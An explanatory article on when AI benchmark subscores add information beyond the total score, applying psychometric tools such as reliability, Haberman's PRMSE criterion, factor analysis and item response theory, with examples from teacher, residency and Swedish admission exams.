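# When AI benchmark subscores tell you more than the total score

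## What a subscore must add to a total score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that developers and outside testers use to score AI models. Most benchmarks have a total score, which is the share of all items the model got right. Many also have subscores, each computed from one part of the items, such as chemistry, algebra, or requests about weapons. A model's subscores together make up its profile, which people read as a list of strengths and weaknesses. Psychometricians, the statisticians of educational and psychological testing, have spent decades working out when that reading is justified.

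Suppose two AI models, A and B, each answer 60 of 100 items correctly on a test that is half chemistry and half mathematics. A gets 36 right in chemistry and 24 in mathematics, while B gets 24 right in chemistry and 36 in mathematics. A company that wants a chemistry assistant would pick A. If A would lead in chemistry again on another 100 items written to the same specification, the subscores reflect a difference between the models, and the company chose well. Otherwise, the company based its choice on a lead that came from the luck of which items were on the test.

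Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, ran roughly this experiment on a human exam. They took the answers of several thousand prospective elementary school teachers and split the exam's 30 mathematics items and 30 science items into three short forms of similar difficulty, with ten items per subject on each. On the first form, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which most people would read as strong in one and weak in the other. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 candidates had the opposite pattern on the first form, with 7 in science and 5 in mathematics. Of these, 49% did better in science on the second form and 50% on the third, so an adviser who had told them science was their stronger subject would have been right only about half the time. Mathematics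 was the easier subject on average, which partly explains why the two groups' results differed.

### True scores, reliability and test length

An examinee's true score is the average score they would get over many equivalent versions of the test. Nobody observes it. The observed score $s$ is the true score $s_t$ plus an error that averages out to zero and has no correlation with the true score, so the variance of observed scores is the variance of true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

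$$r_s = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

Reliability ranges from 0, where every difference between examinees' scores is noise, to 1, where none is. It is also the correlation between scores on two parallel forms, because the true score is the only thing the two forms have in common. In the teacher data, the ten-item science subscores on two forms correlated at 0.42.

The numerator of the reliability formula is true-score variance, so reliability depends on the group of examinees as well as the test. If the group becomes more mixed in ability while the errors stay the same size, reliability rises even though the test is unchanged.

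Noise also hides how closely two scores agree. The disattenuated correlation corrects for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$\rho(s_t, u_t) = \frac{\rho(s,u)}{\sqrt{r_s\, r_u}}$$

Measurement error can make two subscores look more like separate skills than they are. If they correlate at only 0.45 but each has a reliability of 0.5, their disattenuated correlation, which corrects for that error, is 0.90. When the reliabilities are very low, the corrected figure can exceed 1, which is impossible for true scores. Sinharay and colleagues advise treating such subscores as adding nothing to the total score.

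How reliability changes with length follows from the Spearman-Brown formula. Make a test $k$ times as long with items of the same kind, and a reliability of $r$ becomes

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The full 30-item science subscore in the teacher exam had a reliability of 0.72. For a subscore a third as long, the formula predicts 0.46, close to the 0.42 observed on the short forms.

Sinharay and Feinberg (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on subscores, plot this curve for a test whose single items have a reliability of 0.15. The total's reliability is 0.64 with ten items, 0.84 with thirty, 0.91 with sixty and 0.94 with ninety. Since adding items after about thirty makes the total only slightly more reliable, they argue that the main reason for a longer exam is to learn something besides the total. They compare this to the US census. By extending a simple curve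 through past censuses, they came within 0.1% of the official 2020 population, which took about an hour of a statistician's time. The census cost $14.2 billion because it also has to count the people in each of some 11 million blocks, and subscores are like those block counts. If a 60-item exam on this curve is split into six equal subjects, the total still has a reliability of 0.91, but each subscore has a reliability of 0.64.

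### Haberman's criterion

A noisy subscore can be better than no information about the subject, but a reader of the score report already has the total. People who do well on a whole exam usually do well on each part, so the total is also an estimate of every true subscore, and a less noisy one. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2005), Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the American testing organisation ETS, proposed comparing the subscore and the total by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true subscore. Sinharay and colleagues give the derivation in four steps.

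Start with a reader who knows only the group's average subscore $\bar{s}$. The best guess for everybody is $\bar{s}$, and the mean squared error of that guess is $\mathrm{Var}(s_t)$. Any real information about the examinee removes some of this error. The share it removes is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. For an estimate $\hat{s}$,

$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E(\hat{s}-s_t)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)}$$

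Next, estimate the true subscore from the observed subscore by linear regression. The slope is the covariance of $s_t$ and $s$ divided by the variance of $s$. Since the error has no correlation with the true score, that covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(s_t)$, and the slope equals the reliability. The estimate is $\bar{s} + r_s(s-\bar{s})$: it pulls each observed subscore toward the group average, and pulls harder when the subscore is noisy. A regression removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, so

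$$\mathrm{PRMSE}_s = \rho^2(s_t, s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)} = r_s$$

The subscore's PRMSE is its reliability.

Now do the same from the total $x$, whose true score is $x_t$ and whose reliability is $r_x$. The error in the total has no correlation with the true subscore either, so the squared correlation splits into two factors:

$$\mathrm{PRMSE}_x = \rho^2(s_t, x) = \rho^2(s_t, x_t)\; r_x$$

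The total's PRMSE is the total's reliability times the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total.

A subscore has added value when the observed subscore predicts the true subscore better than the total score does, that is, when $r_s > \rho^2(s_t,x_t)\, r_x$.

The two estimates can differ widely for a single person. Sinharay and colleagues imagine a candidate on the teacher exam who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 in total, where the average is 78.6. The candidate's estimated true mathematics score is about 13.1 based on the subscore and about 18.3 based on the total. The PRMSE is 0.85 for the mathematics subscore and 0.76 for the total, so the estimate based on the subscore is probably more accurate.

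Even a subscore based on many items can predict the true subscore less well than the total score does. The same module gives the example of a fifth-grade test with 55 items on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The 55-item subscore has a reliability of 0.85. But those items make up three quarters of the test, so the true subscore and the true total are almost the same quantity (their squared correlation is 0.997), and the total has a reliability of 0.87. The total therefore predicts the true subscore slightly better than the subscore itself does (0.87 versus 0.85). The gap is larger for comprehension (0.78 versus 0.59).

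### A residency exam, and a shortcut

In *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, Feinberg and Wainer (2014) applied the criterion to an in-training exam for residents (doctors in specialist training). The exam has six subscores, and the first four illustrate most of the possible outcomes. The value added ratio in the table is the subscore's PRMSE divided by the total score's PRMSE, so a subscore adds value when its ratio is above 1.

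| | Subscore 1 | Subscore 2 | Subscore 3 | Subscore 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscore reliability (its PRMSE) | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Disattenuated correlation with the rest of the exam | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Total's PRMSE | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Value added ratio | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Ratio by the shortcut formula | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Subscore 1 is reliable and has little to do with the rest of the exam. It is a much better guide than the total to the skill it measures (0.86 against 0.44), so it is clearly worth reporting. Subscore 2 is not worth reporting because it is a worse guide than the total (0.59 against 0.68), mostly because it is noisy.

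Subscore 3 is more reliable than subscore 2 but adds less, with 0.73 against the total's 0.89. Its disattenuated correlation with the rest of the exam is 0.97, so it is in effect a short version of the whole exam, which does the same job better. Subscore 4 has the same reliability, 0.73, but its correlation with the rest is 0.84, and it nearly matches the total (0.73 to 0.74). The entire gap between subscores 3 and 4 comes from distinctness, which a check of reliability alone would miss.

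Feinberg and Wainer also give a shortcut that needs only two numbers:

$$\text{value added ratio} \approx 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the subscore's reliability and $r_2$ is its disattenuated correlation with the rest of the test. The subscore's own items are removed from the rest of the test because an item counted on both sides would correlate with itself, error included. For subscore 2, the equation gives 1.15 + 0.51 × 0.59 − 0.67 × 0.82, or 0.90. Feinberg fitted the equation to simulated exams, and it is rough at the extremes, giving 1.3 for subscore 1 where the full calculation gives 2.0. But it agreed with the full calculation on whether each subscore passed or failed for all twelve subscores of the two exams that Feinberg and Wainer tried. Setting the ratio to 1 shows that a subscore with a reliability of 0.7 needs a disattenuated correlation below about 0.76 to pass,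 while one with a reliability of 0.9 needs a correlation below about 0.91.

### Passing is a low bar for a profile

A ratio just above 1 means only that the subscore is a slightly better guide than the total. *The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores* (Jiang and Raymond, 2018) cites *Guidelines for Interpreting and Reporting Subscores* (Feinberg and Jurich, 2017) for the view that a cut-off of 1 is often too lenient, because it accepts subscores that explain hardly anything beyond the total.

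Haberman's criterion evaluates subscores one at a time, so it isn't enough for anyone who wants to compare them with one another, as the company choosing between A and B does. A profile consists of the gaps between subscores. Each gap contains the noise of both scores, while whatever the two have in common cancels out. Jiang and Raymond study an index by the psychometrician Robert Brennan that evaluates the profile as a whole. It is the share of the variation in observed profiles that comes from true profiles. For two subscores with the same average, spread and reliability, the index equals the reliability minus the correlation between them, all divided by one minus that correlation.

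Suppose both subscores have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.70. Each passes Haberman's test, because its 0.85 exceeds the total score's 0.83. But the index for the profile is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.50, so half the variation in the gap between the two subscores is noise. Across 108 simulated conditions, Jiang and Raymond found that the index averaged 0.63 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.86. In many conditions where the value added ratio favoured reporting the subscores, the index was in the 0.50s, 0.60s or 0.70s. There is no agreed minimum for the index, but a reliability of 0.5 would be very low for a published total score.

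The criterion can also err in the other direction, because it relies on correlations, and a correlation barely changes when a whole group gains on one subscore. Jiang and Raymond give the example of two subscores that correlate at 0.90. If one of them rises by half a standard deviation for half of the examinees, the correlation drops only to 0.873. If one developer gave all its AI models extra training in coding, the correlations could change about as little, but a buyer would still want to know about the gain.

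### Factor analysis and item response theory

Researchers who study AI benchmarks mostly use tools other than Haberman's criterion, most often factor analysis. This method uses the correlations among scores to identify a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could have produced them. A score's loading is how strongly it depends on a factor. The eigenvalues of the correlation table measure the size of each dimension, and they add up to the number of scores. Sinharay and colleagues describe a basic skills exam with six subscores whose largest eigenvalue was 4.3, while the other five were all below 0.5. One dimension therefore accounted for 72% of the variance (4.3 out of 6). Psychometricians call a dimension like that a general factor, and they doubt that such an exam measures six different things.

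Parallel analysis is one way to decide how many factors to keep. The analyst generates random data with the same number of rows and columns as the real data, then keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones, usually at the 95th percentile. With few rows, random data produce fairly large eigenvalues by chance, so the analyst can end up discarding a real but modest second factor.

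Item response theory (IRT) works with single items where factor analysis usually works with scores. In the two-parameter version, the chance that examinee $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the examinee's ability, $b_j$ the item's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination. An examinee whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Discrimination is how steeply the chance rises from there: one unit of ability above the difficulty means an 82% chance if $a_j$ is 1.5 and 62% if it is 0.5. This version has a single ability for everything on the test. Multidimensional versions have several, and if they fit the answers clearly better, that is evidence for distinct subscores.

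### Many items, few AI models

An exam board has thousands of candidates but perhaps only a hundred items, because candidates get tired. AI models don't, so a benchmark can have thousands of items, usually more than the number of models tested, and testers can run it as often as they can afford. Adding items and repeating runs can remove much of the noise in the scores. Running the same items again averages out the randomness in a model's answers. Only new items reduce the error that comes from which items were chosen, because a true score is an average over equivalent versions of the benchmark.

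AI researchers lack examinees. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed 29 AI models on 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Reliabilities, correlations and PRMSE values are all estimated from a pool of examinees, and 29 examinees give imprecise estimates. If the sample correlation between two subscores is 0.80, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.90 with 29 examinees, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 with 1,000. A difference between PRMSE values of 0.85 and 0.83 therefore means little with only 29 examinees.

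Psychometricians have noticed that Haberman's rule compares two sample estimates as though they were exact. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) showed how to use standard statistical tests to check whether the difference between the estimates is larger than chance would explain, and demonstrated them on data from two operational exams. *Added Value of Subscores* (July 2026) returns to the problem, and its subtitle is a question about whether anyone can evaluate added value accurately. If that question is still open with the samples exam boards have, it is harder to answer for AI benchmarks.

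Item response theory (IRT) is affected too. When Sharma and colleagues fitted the two-parameter IRT model, between 14% and 26% of the items had estimated discriminations above 5, a sign that those items happened to split the 29 AI models almost perfectly into stronger and weaker. The researchers capped those values at 5. The estimates also changed with the random starting point of the fitting procedure, although the broad patterns held.

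The paper addressed the problem of its small pool with a method others could copy. It simulated 29 AI models with only one ability and ran the same analysis on them, to see what results would appear when there were no separate subject skills. One statistic was the correlation between ability in a single subject and overall ability, calculated for each of the four subjects with enough items. With only one ability, the true correlation is 1, but the smallest of the four averaged 0.82 across the simulations. Without this baseline, someone who found 0.82 in real data could easily have reported a distinct subject skill.

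They also built separate abilities into the simulation to test how often the analysis would detect them. When the abilities correlated at 0.8, the most sensitive statistic detected them in 79% of the simulated datasets. At 0.9, it detected them in about a third. Another statistic, the correlation with overall ability, detected them only about one time in five even at 0.8. So a failure to find distinct subscores in a pool of this size is decent evidence against large differences between subjects, but very weak evidence against small ones.

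The analysis above treats the AI models as independent draws, but many are closely related. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard that can list the same AI model several times, once for each setting of how long it reasons before answering. Zhu's main sample has 96 rows but 89 distinct AI models. Distinct models can also be related, either because they are successive versions from one developer or because different developers trained them on overlapping internet text. Each related model adds less information than an unrelated one would, so the intervals above are too narrow.

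### What the pool does to the general factor

A bigger pool isn't always better, because the quickest way to enlarge it is to add old and weak AI models. In an invented example, each AI model's true score in each of two subjects is the sum of a general level and a strength specific to that subject. The specific strengths have a variance of 1, and the noise in each subscore has a variance of 1.5. In a pool that runs from very weak to excellent, the general level might have a variance of 9. The true subscores then correlate at 0.90. Each subscore has a reliability of 0.87, which is below the total's PRMSE of 0.88, so the subscores have no added value.

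If we keep only AI models of similar overall strength, the variance of the general level falls to 1, while the items, the noise and the spread of specific strengths stay the same. The correlation falls to 0.50 and reliability to 0.57. The total's PRMSE falls further, to 0.50, so the same subscores now pass.

Real leaderboards resemble the wide pool. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that developers build each AI model to improve on earlier ones. The early models are bad at everything and the late ones are good at everything, which inflates the correlations between benchmark scores. Across 19 AI models with scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first principal component (the single direction along which scores vary most) accounts for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in batteries of human cognitive tests. *A Neuropsychologically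 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 AI models on ten benchmarks, and presents it as strong evidence of a general capability. It may be, but a wide pool would produce much of that 75% even if AI models of equal strength had quite different profiles.

The natural check is to hold overall progress constant and see how much of the general factor remains. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this by adjusting for model size, measured as the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Before this adjustment, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that 19 subtasks shared, and it tracked size moderately well (an R-squared of 0.47). When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation among the subtasks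 fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Developers now keep the size of most leading AI models secret, so Zhu used release date instead. The first factor tracked release date about equally well, with an R-squared of 0.505, and its share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after adjusting for date. The 95% interval for that 15-point drop runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, again wide because the sample has fewer than a hundred AI models. Zhu also warns against treating the date trend as an artefact, since newer AI models really are better.

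Krakauer took a more direct approach, splitting the AI models by release period. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance was 79% for releases up to early 2023, 92% and 80% in the next two periods, and 64% from September 2024. Krakauer calls these results provisional, and they rest on too few AI models to support a trend towards specialisation. The four periods contain three, eight, seven and four AI models, and with only four AI models the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

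Kearns's result is the firmest of these. It suggests a middle position, in which the spread of the pool inflates the general factor but a sizeable general factor remains after the correction. A subscore's added value therefore has to be calculated in a pool of models similar to those being compared. A buyer choosing among this season's leading models learns little from a correlation that is large because the pool includes models from 2023.

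### Better than the others, or good enough

The discussion so far concerns differences among examinees, but some decisions depend on an examinee's level. *How Are Subscores Reported?*, the second chapter of the book on subscores, separates three ways to read a score: against the examinee's other scores, against a comparison group, or against a fixed standard. It uses a lightly fictionalised true story to show the danger of confusing them. A ten-year-old who was above average in mathematics took an assessment that compared each of her subscores with her own overall performance. Her reading was so good that mathematics was reported as a weakness. Her parents took this as proof of a learning disability and pressed the school until it granted her special accommodations.

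Benchmark profiles can be misread in the same way. An AI model's lowest subscore may still be the best among the models compared, or it may be the lowest because the items in that part are harder. On the teacher exam, the average candidate got 25 of 30 in language arts and 17 of 30 in science, so a candidate with 20 in both was below average in language arts and above average in science. Raw percentages from different parts of a benchmark likewise can't be compared until someone adjusts them for difficulty.

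Haberman's criterion does not determine whether an AI model meets an absolute level, and it can reject a subscore that does. Suppose a tester sends each AI model in a pool 200 requests for help with weapons, and every model refuses about 180. The small differences between models are noise, so the refusal subscore has a reliability close to zero and fails the criterion. But the tester still knows that each model's refusal rate is 90%, give or take 4 points, and could have learned this by testing that model alone. If the requirement is 99%, the subscore is enough to show that every model falls short.

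Sharma and colleagues, for example, began their analysis of Humanity's Last Exam with 513 items and discarded 85 because all 29 AI models got them wrong. This is the correct procedure for comparing AI models, since an item that every model fails doesn't help distinguish between them. But those 85 items are among the more informative ones for someone who wants to know whether current AI models can answer such questions. When a score is used to judge ability in this absolute sense, it also matters whether the test requests resemble those the AI model will meet in use. The margin of 4 points covers only the luck of drawing 200 requests from a larger stock of similar ones. Finding out whether that stock resembles real use requires examining the requests, and testing more AI models would not help.

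## Subscores in educational exams

Exam boards can apply Haberman's criterion with more confidence than AI researchers can, because they have thousands of examinees. Most of the exam subscores that researchers have checked fail it. The exam for prospective elementary school teachers is typical, even though its subscores are based on more items than many. It covers four subjects with 30 multiple-choice items each. Sinharay and colleagues calculated both sides of the criterion for all four.

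| Subject | Average score out of 30 | Subscore's PRMSE (its reliability) | Total's PRMSE | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 25.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 19.4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 17.0 | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 17.2 | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

The total predicts mathematics about as well as it predicts the other subjects, with a PRMSE between 0.72 and 0.79 for all of them. Mathematics passes mainly because its own subscore is so reliable, partly because prospective teachers differ more in mathematics than in any other subject on the exam. The middle half of candidates span nine points in mathematics (15 to 24), six in social studies and in science, and four in language arts.

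Language arts falls short by only 0.01 (0.71 against 0.72), which is effectively a tie. The Spearman-Brown formula roughly estimates that the failing subscores would need about 2 more items of the same kind in language arts, 12 in social studies and 14 in science to reach the total's current figure. The real numbers would be a little higher, because extra items also make the total more reliable.

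### Ten-item subscores and categories

Many exams report subscores based on far fewer items. Sinharay and colleagues mention a state score report with seven subscores of five items each. They made the three short forms described earlier, with ten items per subject, by ranking the items in each subject by difficulty and distributing them so that each form got a similar mix.

Of the 384 candidates who scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science on the first form, only 68% did better in mathematics on the second. The module's full results show that 63 candidates tied and 59 did better in science. Only 35, or 9%, again scored at least 8 in mathematics and at most 4 in science. The average gap between the two subjects shrank from 4 points to 1.6. The average candidate on the exam has a gap of about 0.8 points, so roughly three quarters of this group's extra gap on the first form was luck.

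The same data allow a check of Haberman's idea without a theory of true scores. Candidates' total scores on the second form, which include mathematics, predict their science scores on the first form better than their science scores on the second form do. The correlations are 0.50 and 0.42 respectively.

Some testing researchers have suggested reporting each subscore as a category instead of a number, reasoning that teachers can still use a coarse label to decide who needs help. In *A Note on the Use of Categorical Subscores*, Gorney and Sinharay (2025) tested a version of this method proposed by Richard Feinberg and Matthias von Davier. They compared each examinee's observed category with the category of their true subscore, and compared the categories examinees received on parallel forms. They found that the categories were often inaccurate, inconsistent or both, and concluded there was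 little justification for basing teaching decisions on them.

On the first short form of the teacher exam, for example, 6,035 candidates scored 4 or lower in science, which put them at or below the first quartile (the score that cuts off the bottom quarter). An adviser would probably have labelled them weak in science. But 34% of them scored above the first quartile on the second form, and 49% did so on the third. Replacing a score with a category leaves the noise in and hides how close the candidate was to the cutoff.

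Adding items to a subscore makes it classify people more consistently, but the improvement is slow. If scores follow a normal distribution and the subscore has a reliability of 0.72, as the full 30-item science subscore does, about 38% of the people in the bottom quarter on one form would move out of it on a parallel form. With a reliability of 0.90, about 23% would still move out.

### How often exam subscores pass

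*When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value* (Sinharay, 2010) combined a survey of 25 operational tests with a simulation. Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of the tests had no subscore with added value, although examinees receive subscores on several of those 16. The other nine tests averaged at least 24 items per subscore, and even on those only some subscores had added value.

The simulation led to the rule of thumb that a subscore has a reasonable chance of adding value only if it has roughly 20 items or more and its disattenuated correlation with the other subscores is below about 0.85. A distinct subscore can still be too short to add value. *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (2017) quotes Sinharay's finding that subscores with ten items added nothing even when the disattenuated correlation was 0.7, which is very low for an educational test. Having enough items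 doesn't guarantee added value either, as the three failing 30-item subscores on the teacher exam show.

A newer survey of 36 operational testing programmes, *A Survey to Explore the Conditions under Which Subscores Have Added Value* (Sinharay and Feinberg, 2024), found broadly similar results. According to *Book Review* (Edwards, 2025), fewer than one in four of the subscores in that survey were useful.

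Short subscores can be reliable. Sinharay and colleagues point to a well-known personality inventory whose 30 subscores have only eight items each and an average reliability of 0.75. Each subscore covers a narrow trait such as gregariousness, so its items mostly measure the same thing. School subjects are much broader. A mathematics section might include algebra, geometry and chart reading, and people who are good at one of these aren't always good at the others, so a stable score for the whole subject requires more items.

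A second reason is that most exams are designed to produce one good total, so developers often drop items that correlate poorly with the rest. This makes the total more reliable, but it also removes items that could have made the subscores distinct. Edwards thinks the poor record of subscores is probably a direct result of the field's success in building tests that measure one thing. If a client asks for more detail, the testing company can split the items by topic, but the resulting subscores mostly measure the same thing as the total, with fewer items. Even skills that experts consider separate may not produce distinct subscores. A committee identified seven areas of skill for an exam in using information technology, but a factor analysis of the answers found only one factor, and the exam now reports only an overall score.

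Unreliable subscores can easily look distinct even when they measure nearly the same thing. *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* examined a 34-item exam in test theory that 319 psychology students took at a Dutch university. It divided the exam into 20 items on conceptual understanding and 14 on factual knowledge. The two subscores correlated at 0.54, which the paper takes as a sign that they are distinct. But their reliabilities were only 0.58 and 0.52, and correcting for this measurement error raises the correlation between conceptual understanding and factual knowledge to about 0.98. The paper still correctly concludes that neither subscore has added value.

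Averaging over many examinees does not make a weak subscore useful. Testing programmes sometimes report average subscores for each university, assuming that individual errors cancel out. These errors do largely cancel, but averaging also makes the total score more accurate. If universities with strong students are strong in every subject, the average total still carries nearly all the information. Sinharay and colleagues cite examples of institutional average subscores that add no value beyond the average total, and advise checking separately whether such averages add value.

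Haberman's criterion also doesn't measure whether a subscore is useful outside the test. The same authors found very little evidence on this. The one exception they knew of was an unpublished 1981 analysis of a graduate admission exam in psychology, in which subscores were more closely related to the number of courses a candidate had taken in the matching area than to the number taken in other areas. They also found a lack of evidence that subscore feedback helps examinees do better later.

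### The Swedish admission test

The Swedish university admission test is the best-known exception. *Reporting Subscores from College Admission Tests* (Lyrén, 2009) analysed five consecutive administrations of the test, each with about 27,000 to 42,000 examinees. The test had five subtests at the time. The three vocabulary and reading subtests made up the verbal section, and the other two made up the quantitative section. The table gives averages over the five administrations.

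| Subtest or section | Items | Subscore's PRMSE | Total's PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 40 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Swedish reading | 20 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| English reading | 20 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Data sufficiency | 22 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Diagrams, tables and maps | 20 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Verbal section | 80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Quantitative section | 42 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Every subtest except Swedish reading passes, though English reading only just does. Swedish reading fails even though it is no noisier than the subtest on diagrams, tables and maps, which passes. Lyrén suggests that nearly all the other subtests also require some reading comprehension, so the total is a longer and better reading test than the reading subtest.

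This was a surprise, because Haberman had found no added value in the subtests of the SAT, the American admission test. Lyrén tested two explanations. About half of the Swedish examinees are 21 or older, while the SAT is mostly for people finishing high school, so he repeated the analysis on one administration with only those aged 20 or younger. The results were practically the same. He then removed the vocabulary subtest, which accounts for almost a third of the Swedish items and had no counterpart on the SAT, and only two of the four remaining subtests had added value. So the difference seems to come from the tests' content rather than from who takes them.

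A redesign introduced in 2011 was an even better test of this explanation. It has 160 items, split evenly between two sections of four subtests each. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) analysed its first two forms and found that both section scores clearly had added value. On the first form, each had a PRMSE of 0.91 against the total's 0.73, and the disattenuated correlation between the sections averaged 0.57 over the two forms. This matches the SAT, where Haberman found that the verbal and mathematics section scores had added value even though the subtests within them didn't.

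The Swedish subtests did much worse than before, with only two of the eight passing on each form. The diagrams, tables and maps subtest passed on both forms. Mathematical problem solving passed on the first form (0.83 against 0.81) but failed on the second (0.76 against 0.81), while vocabulary failed on the first and passed on the second.

The redesign shortened some of the subtests and made the subtests less distinct. It halved the vocabulary subtest to 20 items and added a sentence completion subtest, and the disattenuated correlation between the two is 0.94. It also added mathematical problem solving and quantitative comparisons, which correlate at 0.97. Because the two subtests in each pair measure nearly the same thing, they strengthen the section scores but weaken the case for reporting each subtest separately. Swedish reading already had 20 items, but it would have needed about 31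 more on the first form and 25 more on the second for its subscore to have added value.

Wedman and Lyrén also compared several methods. Factor analysis found two factors in the new test, matching its two sections, but did not support any single subtest as a separate factor. DIMTEST, a significance test, found that six of the eight subtests were distinct. The methods disagree because a significance test can detect that a subtest differs from the rest without showing that the difference is large, or that 20 items can measure it reliably. Haberman's criterion is more useful for deciding whether to report a subscore.

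They drew repeated samples from their data to see how many examinees the criterion needs. They needed about 1,200 to be at least 95% confident that the result for a subscore would match the result for the whole population. The analysis of Humanity's Last Exam described earlier had 29 AI models. The required number depends on how close the two PRMSE values are, so a smaller pool could still be enough for a clear case like the Swedish quantitative section, but not for most of the subtests.

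### Scoring the wrong answers

Most subscores count the right answers to the items on one subject. In *Constructing Subscores That Add Validity*, Biancarosa, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) instead based three subscores for a reading comprehension test on the types of wrong answers pupils gave, and a fourth on how efficiently pupils arrived at right ones. All four were reliable in a sample of 625 pupils in third to fifth grade, and the three based on wrong answers had added value.

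They then used the subscores to predict which pupils would fail to reach proficiency on a statewide exam. Checking subscores against something outside the test is rare in this literature. Adding the pattern of wrong answers to the total score improved the statistical model in all three grades. The efficiency score helped modestly in fourth and fifth grade but not in third.

The likely reason is that wrong answers contain information the total leaves out. Subject subscores only divide the same right answers by subject, so whatever makes pupils good at the whole test affects every subscore. Two pupils who each miss ten items have the same total, but a teacher would want to treat them differently if one keeps choosing answers that repeat the text without explaining it and the other keeps choosing answers that bring in unrelated ideas.

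That only works if the types of wrong answer correspond to real differences in how people read. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* tested this for a college version by having students describe their thoughts as they read. As expected from the test's design, students with more correct answers made fewer connections to background knowledge that didn't help explain the text. The evidence is still preliminary, and item writers have to plan the wrong options carefully, so the approach can't be added later to a test whose wrong options were chosen only to be plausible.

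Partial credit is another way to get more information from each item. Sinharay's survey and simulation dealt almost entirely with items marked right or wrong. *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items* (Gorney and Sinharay, 2024) studied items with more than two possible scores and found that subscores on such tests have added value more often. An item marked from 0 to 4 can separate examinees who would get the same score on a right-or-wrong item, so a subscore needs fewer of these items to become reliable.

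### Augmented subscores

Haberman's criterion treats the subscore and the total as rivals, but a testing company can also combine them. An augmented subscore is an estimate of the true subscore that uses the rest of the test as well. The simplest kind, which Haberman proposed, is a weighted average of the subscore $s$ and the total $x$:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{s} + a(s - \bar{s}) + b(x - \bar{x})$$

The bars mark group averages. The weights $a$ and $b$ come from a regression of the true subscore on both observed scores, and they depend on the reliabilities, the spread of the scores and the correlations between them. If the subscore had no noise, $a$ would be 1 and $b$ would be 0. If the subscore added no information beyond the total, all the weight would go to the total.

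For mathematics on the teacher exam, $a$ is 0.62 and $b$ is 0.11. The invented candidate from earlier scored 12 in mathematics and 75 in total, which gave estimates of 13.1 from the subscore alone and 18.3 from the total alone. The combined estimate is

$$19.4 + 0.62(12 - 19.4) + 0.11(75 - 78.6) \approx 14.4$$

The combined estimate is much closer to the estimate from the subscore because the mathematics subscore is reliable. If we separate mathematics from the rest of the total, the formula gives mathematics a weight of 0.73 and the other three subjects a weight of 0.11. The candidate has 63 points in those three subjects, about 4 above average. The formula moves the low mathematics score further toward the average than the subscore's own estimate does, then adds a little for the above-average score in the other subjects.

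On this exam, combining the two estimates raises the PRMSE from that of the better single estimate in every subject. It rises from 0.72 to 0.80 in language arts, from 0.85 to 0.87 in mathematics, from 0.74 to 0.79 in social studies and from 0.79 to 0.83 in science. Wedman and Lyrén cite a rule that augmentation is worthwhile if it removes at least 10% of the error the better single estimate leaves. Here it removes between 13% (mathematics) and 29% (language arts). So all four subjects have an estimate worth reporting, although only one of the raw subscores had added value.

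A more general version by Howard Wainer and colleagues gives each of the other subscores its own weight instead of combining them in the total. On the teacher exam it gives almost identical results, with only social studies improving, from 0.79 to 0.80. Multidimensional item response theory usually produces estimates of similar quality. Sinharay and colleagues also discuss cognitive diagnostic models, which estimate the separate skills behind each answer and which researchers have since applied to AI models. They argue that anyone who uses such a complex model should have to show that its scores add something to those from a simpler one.

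Augmentation helps most when a subscore is noisy but related to the rest of the test. On the redesigned Swedish test, it improved the scores on five of the eight subtests enough to satisfy the 10% rule. It barely improved the two section scores, because they were already reliable and each added little information about the other.

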